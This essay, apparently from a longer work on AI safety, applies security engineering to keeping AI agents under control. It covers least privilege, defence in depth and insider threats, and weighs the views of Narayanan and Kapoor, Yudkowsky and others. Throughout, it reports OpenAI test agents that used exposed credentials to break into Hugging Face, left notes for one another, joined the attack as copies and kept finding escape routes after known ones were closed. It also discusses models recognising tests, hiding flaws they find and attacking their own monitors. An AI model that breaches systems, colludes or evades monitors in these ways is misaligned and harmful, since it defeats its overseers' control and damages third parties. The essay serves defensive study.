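In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy had a full description of it. Only the key should need to be secret, because a key is easy to change. For an AI developer, Kerckhoffs's principle means assuming that the model knows how its monitors work. This assumption is realistic, because OpenAI's agents had read the published paper about the test they were taking. The developer should test each monitor against people or models that have a full description of it. Small secrets that change often, such as which runs a person will read this week, are still useful.

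A related rule from Anderson and Needham is not to trust "the secrecy of other people's secrets". The agents that broke into Hugging Face used credentials that other people had exposed. A developer cannot make strangers protect their credentials, so it has to plan for agents finding exposed ones.

Least privilege should be easier to apply to agents than to employees. Employees accumulate access over years in a job, whereas an agent may need the billing records for only an hour, and its access can expire when the task ends. But least privilege can conflict with giving a model enough information to behave well. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss this conflict in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. A model given only a request for a persuasive email cannot determine whether the email is an advertisement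 or part of a fraud. It could judge better if it had a lot of information about the user, but anyone who took control of the model would have that information too.

Security specialists also assume that somebody will eventually get in, and they try to limit the damage. An AI developer can do the same by storing activity logs where agents cannot alter them and keeping clean copies of important systems to rebuild from. Narayanan and Kapoor list further measures from safety engineering, including circuit breakers that automatically stop a system when it passes a set limit, and designs that make actions reversible. The billing company could try its agent's correction on 1% of customers and automatically restore the old version if refunds rose above a certain level.

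A working agent is more like an insider than an outside attacker, because it already has access. Banks guard against dishonest insiders by requiring two people to approve a large payment and barring anyone from approving their own work. A developer can likewise bar an agent from approving its own code or changing the system that monitors it. In its security lessons from the Hugging Face incident in August 2026, OpenAI advises organisations to expect that models may attack the control mechanisms themselves, and to add safeguards against such attacks.

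### What several safeguards are worth

OpenAI also concludes that no single safeguard is fully reliable, so each security goal needs several overlapping, independent safeguards to prevent, detect and limit attacks. This approach is called defence in depth, and most of its value depends on the safeguards being independent.

If three safeguards each fail 5% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in 8,000 (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). But suppose they share a weakness, such as an administrator's password that can switch off all three, and it defeats them all 1% of the time. The chance of total failure is then about 1%, roughly 80 times as high, even though each safeguard still fails only 5% of the time when tested alone.

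| Number of safeguards | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with a shared cause that defeats them all 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | about 1.16% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | about 1.01% |
| 4 | 0.000625% | about 1.00% |

With the shared weakness, adding a fourth safeguard would barely reduce the risk, while halving that weakness would nearly halve the risk. An AI developer's safeguards could share many weaknesses. Several sandboxes may run on the same operating system, several monitors may be copies of one model, and every alarm may go to the same tired person.

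The calculation also treats failure as a matter of chance. An adversary would look for the shared weakness, so the 1% could rise considerably. OpenAI warns that agents can combine flaws, credentials and permissions into routes that people miss when they assess each weakness separately. A developer that tests its safeguards one at a time would not find these routes.

According to OpenAI, a group of agents facing several independent safeguards must get past all of them simultaneously, but this is true only if somebody responds when a safeguard fails. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of getting past each of three safeguards. An AI that has to start again after every failed attempt needs 8,000 attempts on average. If it can keep its place after passing each safeguard, it needs an average of 20 attempts per safeguard, or 60 in all. Noticing an intruder at the first safeguard and sending it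 back to the start can therefore help more than adding another safeguard.

Another option besides adding barriers is to remove what they would protect. Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) gives the example of a computer that stores its users' passwords in a file. An ordinarily paranoid designer keeps adding protection around the file. A designer with the security mindset dislikes having to assume that nobody can read the file, and looks for a way to check passwords without storing them at all. If the billing company has left its database password in the code, the company could monitor whether the agent reads it, but removing the password would be better because the code would then contain no password to protect.

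### An AI compared with a human intruder or insider

An AI developer can try to train its model to have good aims, whereas a company has no such influence over burglars. This training is unreliable, as reward hacking shows, but the developer can retrain or withdraw a model that turns out badly. It can also test the same model a thousand times, giving it the same opportunity to misbehave with small variations, which an employer can't do with an employee.

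These repeated tests are less reliable if the model recognises them. Security specialists know this problem well. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* that malicious software has long behaved harmlessly when it detects that analysts are studying it in a simulated computer.

A developer can also study what happens inside a model, which is called interpretability. Narayanan and Kapoor count this among the defenders' advantages, though they say its value depends on how the system works and how much people invest in interpretability. Limiting what a model knows is harder, but a developer can start each run without memory of earlier runs. This makes long plans difficult unless agents leave notes for one another, as OpenAI's agents did.

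In other ways an AI would be a more dangerous insider than any person. Bank guards are about as clever as the thieves, but people may have to guard an AI that is much better than they are at finding flaws. The threat of prison also deters many dishonest employees, but it is hard to think of a similar deterrent for an agent whose run will end in an hour.

Copies make the insider problem even worse. A bank's two-person rule works because a dishonest employee would have to find a dishonest colleague, and asking the wrong one is risky. If one copy of a model would misbehave in a given situation, another copy probably would too, so having one copy approve another's work gives much less protection than having one person approve another's. For example, most of OpenAI's agents on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face.

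An AI may also help to build the defences against it. OpenAI recommends using AI agents to attack an organisation's own systems continuously, because those systems change quickly and several unrelated changes can together open a gap over a few days. People could not do this as fast or as thoroughly. But a model that searches for gaps could hide one that it or another copy might use later. To check for this, the developer could plant some flaws and count how many the model reports, or give the same search to another company's model. Neither check is perfect, since a model might recognise the planted flaws, but using both would make hiding a gap much riskier for the model.

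### An adversary without hostility

This approach may seem to assume that AI systems are hostile. Quintin Pope, a critic of Yudkowsky, makes a broader objection in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. He thinks that machine learning, like most fields, is unlike computer security. He considers raising a child an important comparison for training a model, and parents do not raise a child by imagining how an enemy would defeat each lesson. A model in training is less exposed to adversaries than a computer on the internet.

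The usual answer is that a system can have the effect of an adversary without any ill will. *AI safety mindset* compares AI safety with computer security on the grounds that a system cleverer than its designers may find unforeseen ways to achieve its goals. Bacteria, for example, have no intentions, yet a drug that kills most of them leaves the resistant ones to multiply, so the treatment selects for resistance. Yudkowsky's dialogue similarly distinguishes a system that enters a strange state by accident from one in which some process is selecting for strange states.

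*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* argues that a developer has an adversary in practice, whatever the agent's motives, if the developer would be safer with a less capable agent. Suppose a developer falsely assumes that an agent has no route to the live customer database. A weak agent may never discover the route, and so behave as if the assumption were true, but a more capable agent is more likely to discover it. *Where does adversarial pressure come from?* adds that a safety assumption is either true or false and cannot be forced like a lock, so the danger comes from the false ones.

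This answer is convincing for agents that work hard on difficult tasks, and it largely fits how agents behaved in 2026. Pope still has a point about training, because the training procedure isn't an adversary of the developer, and some methods from child-rearing or teaching may suit it better than methods from security. But once training has produced an agent that persistently searches for ways around obstacles, comparing it to a well-meaning child is much less reassuring.

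Hostility would still matter, because a hostile agent might disable an alarm that was not in its way, or behave well for months while waiting for an opportunity. Preparing for such an agent takes more work. Anderson and Needham consider explicitness, including about starting assumptions, the most important principle of robust security. So an AI developer should write down whether its safeguards are meant for a careless agent, a stubborn one or one that hides its aims, since safeguards that work well against stubbornness may be useless against concealment.

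### How far ordinary security goes

Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary security and safety engineering can do much to keep AI under control. In their view, discussions of AI control focus too much on two extremes. One is to make the model itself responsible for safety decisions, which they consider too brittle to rely on. The other is to have a person approve every action, but then the person usually approves without checking properly, or the product loses to a cheaper and less safe competitor. They prefer the many methods in between, such as audits, live monitoring and least privilege. They expect companies to adopt these mainly for commercial reasons, because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be worth buying, with regulation covering the cases where commercial incentives are too weak.

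Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence depends on AI not becoming meaningfully more capable than people with AI to help them. They also expect people to notice dangerous systems early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero. They still prefer ordinary policy, and their May 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, sets out the disadvantages of extraordinary measures.

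The best reply comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to begin improving itself rapidly within the next several years. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* agrees that control is an important part of a safety plan, but mostly while AI is close to human level, when control can allow time to find better solutions. The group borrows a joke by James Mickens, who later helped propose the Guillotine containment system. The joke, quoted in *Mickens on Security* (Schneier, 2015), divides all adversaries into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and not-Mossad. Mickens says that a good password and some caution will usually stop not-Mossad, but that nothing will stop Mossad.

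Organisations that face a foreign intelligence service use methods from espionage as well as computer security, and they care a great deal about their staff's loyalty. According to the AI Futures Project, ordinary security can neglect loyalty because it assumes that defenders can be certain some things, such as their spam filter, are on their side, that attackers will not spend a government's resources on one victim, and that hackers will never permanently escape or overturn the legal system. A hostile superintelligence could make all these assumptions false, so the group thinks the priority should be to avoid creating one.

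This is a strong argument against relying on control for ever, but relying on loyalty has limits too. Intelligence agencies investigate their staff carefully and still restrict what each officer can see, because the investigations sometimes fail. An AI on its developer's servers also starts without the money, staff and territory of a national intelligence service. Mickens's own work on Guillotine suggests that he sees some value in barriers even against a powerful adversary.

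The events of 2026 partly support each side. OpenAI's agents failed in a test, before anyone had put them in charge of anything vital, and ordinary precautions would probably have prevented most of the harm. However, OpenAI did not shut them down at the first sign of trouble, and the harm reached another company while the main model was still in testing. The premise about capability looks weakest in security, where Mythos found thousands of flaws that people had missed. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that defenders can use such a model to repair their systems first, which would help a great deal against outside attackers but less against the model doing the repairs.

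### A system that should not need guarding

Yudkowsky thinks that if people must hold an AI back by force, its design has already failed. The Arbital entry *Non-Adversarial Principle* turns this position into a rule that an advanced AI and its operators should never come into conflict. Under this rule, a developer planning an off-switch should first think about how to build an AI that wants the switch to exist, and only then about how to guard it. The entry compares an AI that has to be held back to a toaster with one part that heats the bread and a tiny refrigerator that cools it down again.

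A plan that relies on the AI looking for a way out and failing works only if people have thought of every kind of exit, and they could never be confident of that. If the AI never looks, gaps that nobody thought of matter much less. The entry still recommends an air gap, but only as a fallback. Nuclear plants similarly have containment shells in case the core melts, but their operators don't allow a meltdown just because they expect the shell to hold.

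Before July 2026, some AI security experts thought it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to make governments act, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). The 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island fits Yudkowsky's argument quite well. Part of the core melted, and although the containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material, people rightly treated the accident as a serious failure.

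Nobody knows how to build a capable AI that follows the principle, and the *Non-Adversarial Principle* entry calls this a major open problem. An AI that searches widely for ways to fetch coffee may also search for ways to avoid being switched off, because it cannot fetch coffee when it is off. If a developer suppresses this reasoning in one place, it tends to come back in another. Developers who followed the principle strictly might have to stop building such systems, which is what Yudkowsky wants. Those who continue need barriers in the meantime. They also need tests that give a model a chance to misbehave, because otherwise they could not find out whether it would.

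Even so, these developers could adopt part of the principle now. The entry says that when an AI tries to escape, its makers should be astonished and should find out which of their assumptions was wrong. OpenAI instead closed the routes it knew about in early July and resumed testing. This did not stop its agents from searching for other routes, and they soon found one.

### Safety training as endless patching

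Williams-King, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues apply a similar criticism to how developers train models to behave. After a model has learned from an enormous amount of text, developers train it further on examples of requests it should refuse, a stage called safety fine-tuning. Somebody finds a way round this training, developers train the model to resist that method, and somebody finds another. Attacks take far fewer resources than defences, so the researchers expect attackers to keep winning. They cite a comparison of nine attacks and four defences that found the defences "generally ineffective".

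They see the same pattern in memory errors, which still account for about 70% of reported software vulnerabilities. Decades of patches have not eliminated these errors, and the lasting solution is to use programming languages that make them impossible. They argue that AI likewise needs to be designed for safety from the beginning. Where a failure would be catastrophic, they want formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system meets an exact description of what it should do.

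This kind of reliability is expensive even for ordinary software. Williams-King and colleagues report that professional programs contain about 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines, while NASA spent about $30 million a year to get a 400,000-line program down to 0.01 bugs per 1,000 lines. NASA therefore spent about $75 per line each year to have four bugs in the program instead of 6,000 to 20,000. It has still lost missions worth hundreds of millions of dollars to software problems.

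The comparison with patching somewhat understates how well patching has worked. Automatic updates did much to make major worms rare, and years of work made browsers far harder to attack, without anyone proving that the software was perfect. AI also has no obvious equivalent of a safer programming language. NASA's programmers could read their code and state exactly what it should do, but nobody can yet do either for a large model. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that training a model to refuse misuse is brittle, and think this is unlikely to change, but they would put the main defences around the model instead of waiting for a new design.

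Patching may work least well on a model's own misbehaviour. Testers can usually tell whether a software patch has removed a flaw, but training a model against a behaviour may only make that behaviour harder to see, as Google found when it penalised shortcuts that a model openly stated.
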